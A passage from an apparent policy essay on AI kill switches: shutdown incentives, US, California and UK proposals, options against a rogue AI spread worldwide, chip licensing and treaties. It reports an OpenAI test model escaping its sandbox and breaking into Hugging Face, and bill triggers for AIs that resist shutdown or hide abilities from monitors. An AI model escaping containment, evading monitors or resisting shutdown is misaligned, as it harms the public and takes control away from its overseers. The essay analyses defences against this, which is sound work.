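The model also includes only one person, who knows what the plan is worth. A real AI might receive a shutdown order from a thief or a rival company, and that order would not be evidence of whether the plan is good for the AI's owner. The AI should arguably ignore a thief, but an AI that can decide which orders are legitimate can also reject its owner's orders as illegitimate. It may be safer to take that decision away from the AI by using a switch that works whether or not the AI agrees.

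### Why an owner might not use the switch

Even an AI that would accept being switched off may keep running because its owner doesn't want to stop it. Michael Vermeer told Hall that a local switch is "probably technically trivial", since someone can just unplug a cable. But he thinks owners have incentives not to use one, because a shutdown disrupts their operations and helps their competitors.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company would lose $100 million by pausing a model, and there is a 5% chance that an alarm is real. If the alarm is real, the AI will do $20 billion of damage, of which the company will pay $1 billion. The company's expected loss from carrying on is only $50 million, so it doesn't pause. Society's expected loss is $1 billion, ten times the cost of pausing.

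Making companies pay for more of the damage would help. In this example, the company would pause if it expected to pay more than $2 billion. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November to hold it legally responsible for attacks by its agents. But a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for the worst accidents.

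A company can also commit itself in advance, as OpenAI has done with its 30-minute rule, so that nobody has to weigh lost revenue during an emergency. It could still drop the rule if competitors without one were winning its customers. This may be partly why some people in the industry want a legal requirement. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC that the AI industry has a gas pedal but no brake pedal (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026).

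A government that relied on a model in a conflict might be even more reluctant than its developer to switch it off. The Pentagon has said that the US military is becoming an "AI-first" fighting force, under agreements with OpenAI, Google and others.

### The federal bills

The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July. The Hugging Face break-in drew attention to the bill but didn't inspire it, since the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026).

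The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. It applies to companies that offer these systems through an online service or similar means and earn at least $500 million a year from them. Each company would have to be able to suspend a user, cut off all users, stop the model from running, and shut it down completely.

These definitions leave gaps. A developer that only publishes open weights doesn't run an online service, so the bill would probably not apply to it. A company might also argue that the bill doesn't cover a model it uses only internally. And as computing gets cheaper, equally dangerous systems could fall below the $100 million threshold. The Department of Homeland Security could close some of these gaps when it updates the definitions, which the bill would require it to do every year.

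The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, or a milder step, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that at least one of these things had happened outside structured testing:

- The AI interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
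- It hid an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The bill wouldn't let the Secretary order a shutdown just because an AI was capable of causing a catastrophe, although Congressman Ted Lieu describes the power as covering AI systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The Secretary could act after an incident that harmed nobody, since three of the four triggers don't require any damage.

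OpenAI was testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face, so a company in the same position might claim that the exception for testing applied. The government could reply that the test ended when the agents left the test environment. That reading is more sensible, but lawyers shouldn't have to settle the question during an emergency.

After an order, the company would have to notify its users and preserve the model's weights and records, so the order would suspend the model rather than destroy it. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't respond within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

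A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. That would be crushing for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, or about $1.4 million a day. But a company that takes in $100 million a day might prefer to pay the fine. The government could also ask a court to intervene, which would probably be a stronger threat to a company that size.

The bill gives companies 15 days to report an incident, nearly four times as long as OpenAI's models were loose. So in a fast emergency, stopping a model would depend mainly on the company's own switch. The government's power would be more useful against a company that refused to act or wanted to restart its model too soon.

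In mid-September the bill was still in committee, according to Hall. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, that would require AI companies to build an emergency off-switch for their superintelligent models (Anadolu Agency, *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*, 2026). On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked it (Touchberry, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, 2026). Because one objection was enough, we can infer little from it about how many senators support the bill.

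Paul argued that Congress could kill innovation if it rushed to act before people understood the technology. This is a reasonable objection to detailed rules for building AI, because those rules could soon be out of date. It is a weaker objection to requiring a way to stop an AI, because people need an off-switch most for machines they don't fully understand. The harm to innovation would depend mostly on how often someone used the switch.

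Representative Tom Kean, a New Jersey Republican, has also introduced kill-switch legislation. None of these federal bills has become law.

### California's plan

California may act first. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September that revived the idea of a kill switch, two years after he vetoed a bill that included one. The order asked for recommendations but didn't give anyone the power to shut down an AI. Newsom appointed four experts to advise on the recommendations, including Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment and regulation, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office.

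The recommendations, released on 18 November, would require companies to prepare shutdown procedures and have them verified, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost reports that the state could use this power if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. Under the Lieu-Moran bill, by contrast, the Secretary could act even if the company was cooperating.

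The panel also wants companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and it wants independent auditors to test the companies' models. State officials might assign the auditors, because an auditor that depends on a company for work may be reluctant to criticise it. Independent audits would give the state better evidence for a shutdown order than the company's own account.

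The recommendations aren't binding. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority" into law. Because several of the largest AI companies are based in California, a state order could affect customers around the world. If Congress also passed a law, either the state or the federal government might be able to stop the same model. This would help if one of them were too slow, but companies would have to worry about orders from both.

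### Misuse of the switch

A switch that can stop a dangerous AI can also stop a useful one. An attacker who gained control of it could cut off AI service to all of a company's customers at once, or threaten to unless the company paid. A hostile state might want to disable its rival's AI just before an attack. An attacker would gain more by stealing a broader switch, which is a good reason to have many narrow switches instead of one central one.

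Requiring two people to approve a shutdown also makes misuse harder, but it makes the switch less reliable. Suppose each of two officials would wrongly approve 10% of unjustified shutdowns and wrongly refuse 10% of justified ones, independently of the other. If both must agree, only 1% of unjustified shutdowns go ahead, but 19% of justified ones are blocked. It therefore makes sense to require two approvals for shutting down a data centre, but not for pausing a single agent, because a mistaken pause does little harm.

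The government could misuse a switch that it lawfully controls. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power in the Lieu-Moran bill. Any administration might be tempted to use it to punish a company that had criticised it or to help a competitor it liked. Klaassen and Frazier warn that it is "dangerously unclear" who would use these switches, on what, and when.

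The Lieu-Moran bill answers most of these questions, but its last trigger is very broad. AI agents often do small things that nobody intended, so a hostile Secretary could probably find a qualifying incident at any large AI company. The company's main protection would be the requirement that the order be proportionate, but a court might not consider that until the company had been shut down for weeks. A company that earned $100 million a day could lose $500 million while waiting for the Secretary to reconsider.

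Supporters can reply that the government already has less orderly ways to stop a model. Lieu points out that the Department of Commerce "awkwardly" used an export law to keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models from the public for a time. His bill would at least require a specific incident, a report to Congress and a way to appeal. This is a good argument for a clear procedure, but the bill would add a new power without taking away the old ones. A stronger safeguard would be to make each order expire after a few days unless a court renewed it.

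### Hospitals, power grids and other users

Even a justified shutdown could be dangerous. If a hospital uses a model to check prescriptions, or a grid operator uses one to balance electricity supply, stopping it suddenly could kill people. Officials might hesitate to use the switch for this reason, so an AI that many essential services depend on could become almost impossible to stop, even if it never resisted.

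The Lieu-Moran bill partly addresses this. It would require Homeland Security, when writing its rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and a range of milder steps, such as slowing a model down or disabling one of its abilities. Another option would be to move essential services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. If a new version started to misbehave, the hospital could go back to the old one within minutes.

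A backup may fail for the same reason as the original, though. An earlier version of a model may share the same flaw. A different company's model might not, but that company would need enough spare chips to serve thousands of new customers at once. For the most essential services, it would be safer to keep a simpler program or trained staff who can do the work without AI, even though this costs money every year and may never be needed.

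Nobody can be sure a backup works until they have tried it. California's panel wants developers of large AI systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down. Hospitals and grid operators could take part in these demonstrations by switching to their backups for an hour on a quiet day. Any that couldn't cope would have time to fix the problem before a real emergency.

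## Whether all advanced AI could be switched off

A government can order a company within its borders to shut down a model, but no government can order every company in the world to do so. Proposals for a universal kill switch try to solve this problem, usually with one of two aims. One is to stop a rogue AI that has already copied itself around the world. The other is to halt frontier AI (the most capable systems) while known companies and governments still run it in known data centres.

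Stopping a rogue AI and halting all advanced AI need different tools. A rogue AI may be on machines whose owners don't know it is there, and stopping it could mean damaging shared infrastructure. A general halt can begin with a list of buildings and the people in charge of them. The difficulty is persuading rivals to agree and then checking that they have stopped.

### Stopping a rogue AI that has spread

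In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers a catastrophe in which an AI has spread across the world and threatens humanity. He looks only at responses that the United States could carry out alone, at short notice and with global reach. He therefore leaves out cutting the power to particular data centres, which would be better if the AI were in only a few places.

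The most violent response is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear weapon that explodes far above the ground creates a brief electric field of up to 50,000 volts per metre. That is enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna and destroy the small components connected to it. But a building with metal siding and no windows cuts the field to a tenth of its strength, and Vermeer suspects that large data centres may be well shielded.

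Each explosion also produces a field above 75% of its maximum strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

The pulse might damage power grids more than the AI's chips. Losing the grid would hurt both the AI and the people fighting it, and an AI with shielded robots or backups might recover first. Other nuclear states could easily mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war. Vermeer doubts this option is viable.

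Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, and he describes three ways to attempt it:

- **Routing:** Networks tell one another which addresses they can reach. If all the large companies that form the internet's backbone withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. The US government would need control of nearly all these companies, and many are foreign.
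- **Names:** The domain name system turns website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. It relies on 13 root servers and 12 organisations that operate them, nine of which have their headquarters in the United States. This makes it an easier target, but other computers keep copies of the records, so many lookups would work for about another day. An AI could also store the numerical addresses and ignore the names.
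- **Physical connections:** The world has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. The rest could still travel by satellite, private cable or smaller exchange points.

A damaged internet would hinder an AI from spreading more than it would hinder existing copies from coordinating. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, a terabyte of model weights takes about 22 hours to send, while a short instruction takes a fraction of a second. The damage could also cut people off from banking and emergency services and disable the control systems of some power grids. Even a complete internet shutdown would only contain the AI, because each copy could keep running on its own machine. People would then have to find those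 copies without using the internet.

Vermeer's last option is to send specialised AI against the rogue. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue's copies and delete them. Either could reach any machine it could break into, but it might damage that machine or escape control itself. Restrictions that kept it under control might also make it too weak to defeat the rogue. But its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue might have to steal computing power. Vermeer thinks this is the most likely of the three options to work, though he calls it highly speculative.

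He suggests using specialised AI first, then an internet shutdown, and a pulse only as a last resort. The order matters because these hunter AIs can't reach infected machines once the internet is down, and they can't run if a pulse has destroyed their data centres.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) also recommends escalating in steps when an AI is hostile, but prefers automatic circuit breakers when the loss of control is accidental. Disconnecting one server automatically is sensible, but automating anything on Vermeer's list would be reckless.

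Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't stop an AI that had spread this far, so preventing that spread is essential. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) likewise urges governments to help protect model weights and training techniques. Planning with other countries would also create better options than those in Vermeer's study, because each country could isolate its own infected data centres, so the United States wouldn't have to act alone against the whole world.

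### What participants wanted in RAND's exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials, played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, the participants learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which were now spreading around the world and taking over factories.

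Participants badly wanted to know who was responsible, because the best responses to the possible culprits conflicted. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to prepare for a confrontation in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If the culprit was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. Some steps made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be infected and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

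They also wanted to shut down only the most dangerous or vulnerable systems. They doubted the government could do this, since it would need the cooperation of the companies that make and operate the machines, some of them abroad. Some participants wanted physical switches built into robots and vehicles, in case the AI had already taken over their software.

Their other requests included backups for finance, food and health care; communications the AI couldn't compromise; and ways to counterattack. Participants in all four runs wanted a back channel to China. They didn't have to show that any of these measures would work, so the exercise is better evidence of what the government lacks than of what would stop a rogue AI.

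The United States and China have since made some progress on the back channel. On 26 September 2026 they announced they would set up a channel to handle AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

### How chip licensing would work

Frontier AI in known data centres is much easier to stop. The United Nations panel estimates that the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers. If both governments ordered operators to switch off their supercomputers, most of that computing power would go offline without new technology. But each government would want proof that the other had stopped, and neither controls the other 10%.

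One possible solution is to build the controls into the chips. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed this in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. A licensing scheme could work as follows:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a unique identity and a security module, a protected circuit that can recognise the licensing authority's digital signature.
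2. The chip's owner asks the authority for a licence, perhaps after showing where the chip is and who uses it.
3. The authority signs a licence with a secret key. The licence names the chip and has an expiry date.
4. The security module checks the signature, and also checks that nobody has tampered with the chip's basic software.
5. When the licence expires, the module slows or stops the chip unless the owner has a new one.

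As with a keep-alive signal, the authority stops a chip by sending nothing, but it has to wait for the old licence to run out. If licences last *L* days and owners renew them at evenly spread times, the share of chips still running *t* days after renewals end is

1 − *t*/*L*.

If the authority stopped renewing 90-day licences, two-thirds of the chips would still be running after 30 days. With seven-day licences, every chip would stop within a week, but a week-long failure of the authority's own computers would also shut down the world's AI services.

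Security is the main technical weakness. A chip's owner can spend years looking for a flaw in it, perhaps with a government's help, and one flaw might unlock every chip of that design. Nvidia objects that building a kill switch into a chip would create a weakness for hackers and hostile states to exploit, as its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025). Both problems become more serious as more of the world's chips depend on the same design and keys.

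### A temporary pause or a treaty

Buterin described a version of this idea in his 2025 review of d/acc, as something to try if making companies legally liable for harm wasn't enough. To keep running, industrial AI chips would need new signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties. Each signature would apply to all the chips, so nobody could keep one country's chips running while stopping another's. He wants it to be possible to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two, to give people more time to prepare for advanced AI.

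The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, wants a longer and stricter halt. In 2025 its researchers argued that governments should build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. They then drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of many smaller ones. Members would track AI chips and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The treaty would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer, but people could keep using existing AI.

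The training limit is low. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 20 times as many operations as the limit allows. The next table shows how quickly different numbers of H100 chips could reach the limit if each carried out 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its maximum.

| Computing power, in H100 equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|
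| 16 (MIRI's threshold for monitoring) | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days |
| 17,000 (1% of OpenAI's total) | 41 hours |
| 81,000 (Huawei's Horinger site) | 9 hours |
| 1,112,000 (Colossus 2) | 37 minutes |

*Calculated times. Large clusters would probably be less efficient than this.*

The table helps explain why MIRI would monitor such small clusters, since an undiscovered group of 1,000 chips could exceed the limit within a month. It also shows that Buterin's pause would greatly slow frontier AI development but not stop it, because OpenAI could still exceed MIRI's limit every two days if it kept 1% of its computing power.

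### What the switch would miss

Chips already in use are the largest gap, because most owners have no reason to install a switch that works against them. Suppose the world's total computing power doubles every year (an invented rate), every new chip needs a licence, and the old ones keep running. Licensed chips would make up 90% of total computing power after about 3.3 years and 99% after 6.6 years. Even then, the unlicensed chips could still train models like today's. In the meantime, governments could cover many of the old chips quickly by putting inspectors in the biggest existing data centres.

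Smuggled chips are harder to inspect. CNAS researchers estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in the previous year, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those were all as powerful as H100s, they could fill 140 clusters of 1,000 chips. Governments could track shipments, check inventories and require chips to report their location. Requiring chips to have a renewable licence to run would also help, because smugglers couldn't renew it, though they could still use older chips that work without one.

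A licensing scheme run from Washington would also miss chips that China makes for itself. Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia, but its Horinger site alone could reach MIRI's training limit in nine hours. Foreign customers who feared an American switch would have another reason to buy Huawei's chips, so a scheme controlled by only one country could gradually cover a smaller share of the world's chips.

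No system of chip controls can fully shut down models whose weights are already public. MIRI's proposed treaty would leave clusters of 16 H100 chips unmonitored. Such a cluster has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion weights at one byte each, which is larger than DeepSeek's V3. The treaty could therefore prevent the development of more capable models, but it could not stop a criminal from running one that is already public. The best open-weight models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, so more capable models would become public with each month that a halt is delayed, and the halt could not undo their release.

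Finally, a fixed limit on training compute becomes less effective as methods improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, four years from now a training run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model that would need 64 times as many today. Progress would probably be slower during a halt, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. MIRI's ban on research is meant to slow it further, but inspectors would find it much harder to detect banned research than a data centre.

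### Who would hold the keys

A single country could act fastest, because its government wouldn't have to persuade anyone else, but it could also cut off its allies. The G7, a group of large democracies, saw this drawback in June 2026. Euronews' *G7 summit* (2026) reports that the US government had just barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's most powerful models, and that the company quickly complied. If the United States also held the keys to the chips, it could stop its allies from running even their own models.

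Sharing the keys among several signatories makes abuse harder, but much depends on what happens when they disagree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three signatories decide independently. Each has a 2% chance of trying to stop the chips in a year with no good reason for a halt, and a 90% chance of trying to stop them in a real emergency.

| Rule | Chance of an unjustified halt in a year | Chance of a halt in a real emergency |
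|---|---|---|
| One country decides | 2% | 90% |
| Any one of the three can stop the chips | 5.9% | 99.9% |
| Any two of the three can stop them | 0.1% | 97.2% |
| All three must agree to stop them | less than 0.001% | 72.9% |

Buterin's design follows the second rule because the chips need all three signatures to keep running. Letting any two signatories stop the chips would avoid most mistaken halts and still work in nearly all emergencies. But neither the United States nor China would readily accept a rule that let the other two signatories switch off its AI. The two countries' decisions also wouldn't be independent, because each would consider how a halt affected the other.

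A signatory could also exploit the all-or-nothing rule by hiding unlicensed chips. If two countries each have 100 units of licensed computing power and one secretly has another 20, its advantage in normal times is small. But if it withholds its signature, the licensed chips stop working, leaving it with 20 units and its rival with none. Licensing would therefore also need inspections to make sure neither side had a large hidden reserve.

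A treaty could rely on inspection without giving anyone keys to another country's chips. Each government would shut down its own data centres, and foreign inspectors would check that it had done so. This would be easier to negotiate, since no government would risk having a foreign power turn off its hospitals' computers. But inspectors can only report violations, and someone else must decide how to respond. MIRI's draft would ultimately let members disable a forbidden project by force, which, like deterrence by sabotage, could start a war.

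Inspectors would find a total shutdown much easier to check than a partial one, because a data centre that uses almost no electricity isn't training anything. If the data centre is allowed to serve customers, inspectors must find out whether some of its chips are secretly training a new model. But a total shutdown would also do the most damage to people who depend on AI.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

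Governments discussed AI a great deal in 2026 but did little to create a universal kill switch. In about six weeks that summer, the G7 leaders met AI executives in Évian, France, and the United Nations convened its 193 member states in Geneva, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

On 21 September, leaders of a group of countries called for frontier AI to stay under human control, in an initiative led by Finland and Norway. They warned that AI systems had got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). By the next day, the group included 21 countries and the European Commission. It wanted mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Tests could show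 that a model was dangerous, but somebody would still need the power to stop it.

Most of the world's frontier AI is outside these countries, but they have some influence over it. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines used to print the most advanced chips. Restricting those machines could limit the production of future chips, but wouldn't affect those already in data centres. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, wants countries to shut unsafe companies out of their markets. A company might give up a small market rather than stop a project, but giving up all of Europe would be much harder.

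In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) says that US President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI during United Nations meetings. At the same meetings, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

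China's public position is more favourable to cooperation. In September, Xi Jinping told Trump that their countries could keep talking about AI and work together to prevent its misuse, according to the Chinese account in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026). When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xi's statements don't commit China to inspections or shared keys. China also has far fewer chips, so the United States would have more to lose from a halt and might suspect that China supported one for that reason.

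The two leaders did agree that humans should make major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. Teige (2026) reports in *Finland’s AI Safety Push* that governments and leading AI companies separately pledged in Paris on 9 November to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities and to warn one another when something goes seriously wrong.

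The warnings could be valuable even without a treaty, because a government can't switch off an infected data centre that it doesn't know about. American and Chinese officials could next hold a joint exercise in which each side isolates one of its own data centres and proves to the other that it has stopped. Neither side would have to hand over any keys, and both would learn how long a real halt might take.

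### What can be stopped, and how fast

| What needs to stop | Who could stop it | How fast, once they decide |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model on its developer's own machines | The developer | Minutes |
| Training in a known data centre | The operator or electricity supplier, perhaps on a government's orders | Minutes, or days if the operator resists |
| Most frontier AI in the United States and China | Both governments together | Days to switch it off, and probably weeks to verify |
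| Chips that need a weekly licence | Whoever holds the keys | Up to a week, but only for chips that have the necessary hardware |
| Older, smuggled or hidden chips | Their owners, or local authorities that find them | Weeks to years, and some might never stop |
| Open-weight models | Nobody everywhere, although authorities can seize machines that run them | Never completely |
| A rogue AI on machines around the world | Nobody reliably | Unknown, and perhaps never |

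*Times are rough estimates and don't include the time needed to notice a problem or reach an agreement.*

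## The "fight fire with fire" argument against a universal kill switch

A kill switch meant to be universal would probably miss hidden chips, open-weight models and AIs that had already spread. Some critics think this would make it worse than no switch at all, because it would disarm the people who could have fought whatever it missed. They would rather fight fire with fire, by keeping well-run AIs switched on to resist dangerous ones. Their argument goes like this:

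1. Some actors will keep running their AIs after an order to stop.
2. The actors who obey will switch off AIs that could have helped to resist the others.
3. People can resist a powerful AI only with AI of similar strength.
4. So a shutdown makes the worst case worse, because a hostile actor that ignores the order will face much weaker opposition than before.

The argument applies only to a switch that is called universal but would shut down only some AIs, which is the only kind anyone knows how to build. It also assumes that the actors who disobey a shutdown order are more dangerous than those who obey. That is likely if they are criminals, but a government might disobey because it didn't trust whoever gave the order.

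### From a moratorium to a kill switch

In WIRED in 2023, Brin argued against a proposed moratorium on developing AI by quoting Yaser Abu-Mostafa, a computer scientist at Caltech: "Good guys will obey rules … The bad guys will not." Abu-Mostafa's point was that someone else would build the technology anyway. The remark also sums up the case against a kill switch.

A moratorium would leave existing AIs running, so the good guys would lose only further progress. A kill switch would also take away the AIs they already had. Abu-Mostafa's reasoning is therefore more worrying for a kill switch, at least if the shutdown is long.

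In *Only a good guy with an AI can stop a bad guy*, the journalist O'Malley (2026) adapts a slogan of the American gun lobby. He argues that even if "we" could control our own AIs, other countries would still develop theirs, and that China has consistently been only months behind the United States. This is good evidence that no single country can switch off all advanced AI. But unlike a criminal group, China might agree to limits if its rivals accepted them too.

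### What British politicians proposed and said

The British proposal was much narrower than a universal switch. In June 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel tried to add a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which tightens security rules for essential services. UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists eleven other sponsors, including Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs.

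The clause would have allowed regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre, or a particular AI system running in one. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an AI, acting on its own or for a person, had helped to compromise important computer systems and that this posed a catastrophic risk. Data centres would have had to install shutdown equipment and hold regular exercises, and the minister would have had seven days to explain any shutdown to Parliament.

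MPs debated the clause on 16 June, a month before the Hugging Face break-in became public. Sobel said that Greater London is Europe's largest data-centre market (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Luke Myer, another Labour MP, supported last-resort powers for data centres in the same debate (Hansard, 2026). He described a 2020 cyberattack on his local council that left about 135,000 residents without online services, and linked it to Conti, a Russian criminal group. A British off-switch would have done little to stop attackers in Russia.

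Sobel's clause didn't go to a vote. MPs voted down three other amendments and then passed the bill, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). By early September members of the House of Lords were calling for similar emergency powers. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports the objection that Britain also needs to rely less on foreign technology.

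The Cabinet Office rejected a kill switch on 11 September because it wouldn't reach AI in other countries. In a BBC story quoted by Slashdot, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that Britain would still be "steamrolled" by superintelligences created in the United States.

According to both statements, a British switch would do little good. This is a weaker claim than the full "fight fire with fire" argument, which is that a switch would do harm. A minister came closer to the full argument in January by claiming that Britain's best protection was to lead in AI.

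The government's objection is correct about foreign attackers, but it leaves open what ministers would do if the dangerous AI were running in London. The claim that a switch would disarm defenders is weak against Sobel's clause, because a minister could stop one AI system and leave the rest running. The claim would be stronger if the minister closed a whole data centre that defenders were using.

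More than 70 MPs and peers then asked Andy Burnham to back a separate ban on superintelligence, also proposed by Sobel. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), the government said this wasn't the right approach either. It has put more money into defence instead. The Prime Minister's Office says the Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. A government could fund these defences and also have a kill switch.

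### How a shutdown changes the balance

Whether a switch helps or harms depends on how much of each side it stops. In an invented world, defenders hold 95 units of compute and violators, who will try to ignore any order to stop, hold 5. The defenders have an advantage of 19 to 1. After a shutdown,

new ratio = old ratio × share of defenders still running ÷ share of violators still running.

The defenders' advantage therefore shrinks whenever the switch stops a larger share of defenders than of violators. The next table shows the harm under three switches in two simple cases. In the first, harm is proportional to the ratio of the violators' strength to the defenders'. In the second, it is proportional to the violators' strength alone.

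| What the switch stops | Defenders left | Violators left | Ratio | Harm if relative strength matters | Harm if only violators' strength matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95 | 5 | 19 to 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 90% of defenders | 9.5 | 5 | 1.9 to 1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 90% of both | 9.5 | 0.5 | 19 to 1 | 100 | 10 |
| Half the violators | 95 | 2.5 | 38 to 1 | 50 | 50 |

*Invented numbers. Harm without a shutdown is set at 100.*

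The argument that a selective switch makes things worse requires harm to depend on the ratio of the violators' strength to the defenders', in which case stopping only the defenders is a disaster. If harm depends only on the violators' strength, stopping the defenders changes nothing, because the violators have 5 units before and after. A switch that stops 90% of both sides would achieve nothing if the ratio matters, but would prevent nine-tenths of the harm if only the violators' strength matters.

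The contest to find and fix software flaws depends heavily on how much AI each side has, while designing a pathogen depends more on the attacker's own strength. If the design took one unit of compute running for a year, violators with 5 units would finish in about ten weeks, while violators with 0.5 would need two years, giving the police much longer to find them.

Even when the ratio matters, the defenders may have a larger advantage than they need. If they need *k* times as much compute as the violators to win, cutting their advantage from 19 to 1.9 changes the result only when *k* is between 1.9 and 19, since they would win anyway if *k* were lower and lose anyway if it were higher. The premise that resistance takes AI of "similar strength" suggests that *k* is about 1, in which case the defenders would still win after this shutdown. They would lose if a shutdown stopped 99% of them, because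 they would have 0.95 units against the violators' 5.

The argument also weakens if the dangerous AI is running on machines whose owners would obey a shutdown order. Suppose that the 5 hostile units belong to a single rogue AI, which has stolen 4 of them from law-abiding companies. If those companies switch off 90% of all their machines, without knowing which ones the rogue is using, the defenders keep 9.5 units and the rogue keeps about 1.4. The defenders' advantage is then 6.8 to 1, compared with 1.9 to 1 if the rogue kept all 5 units. If the rogue had stolen all 5, the ratio would stay at 19 to 1 and the rogue would lose nine-tenths of its units. A company that could find the stolen machines would do better to stop only those.

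### The Hugging Face break-in

Supporters of the argument can point to a real case in which restrictions on AI hindered a defender. In July 2026, a pre-release OpenAI model called GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers and researchers. The model was loose for four days. According to DW, it was trying to complete its assigned task.

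Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Six days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged a "significant security incident". Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, called the break-in a "wake-up call" and told the BBC that it was very different from the usual cyberattack. He expected such attacks to become among the most common, and thought most companies didn't realise how much had changed.

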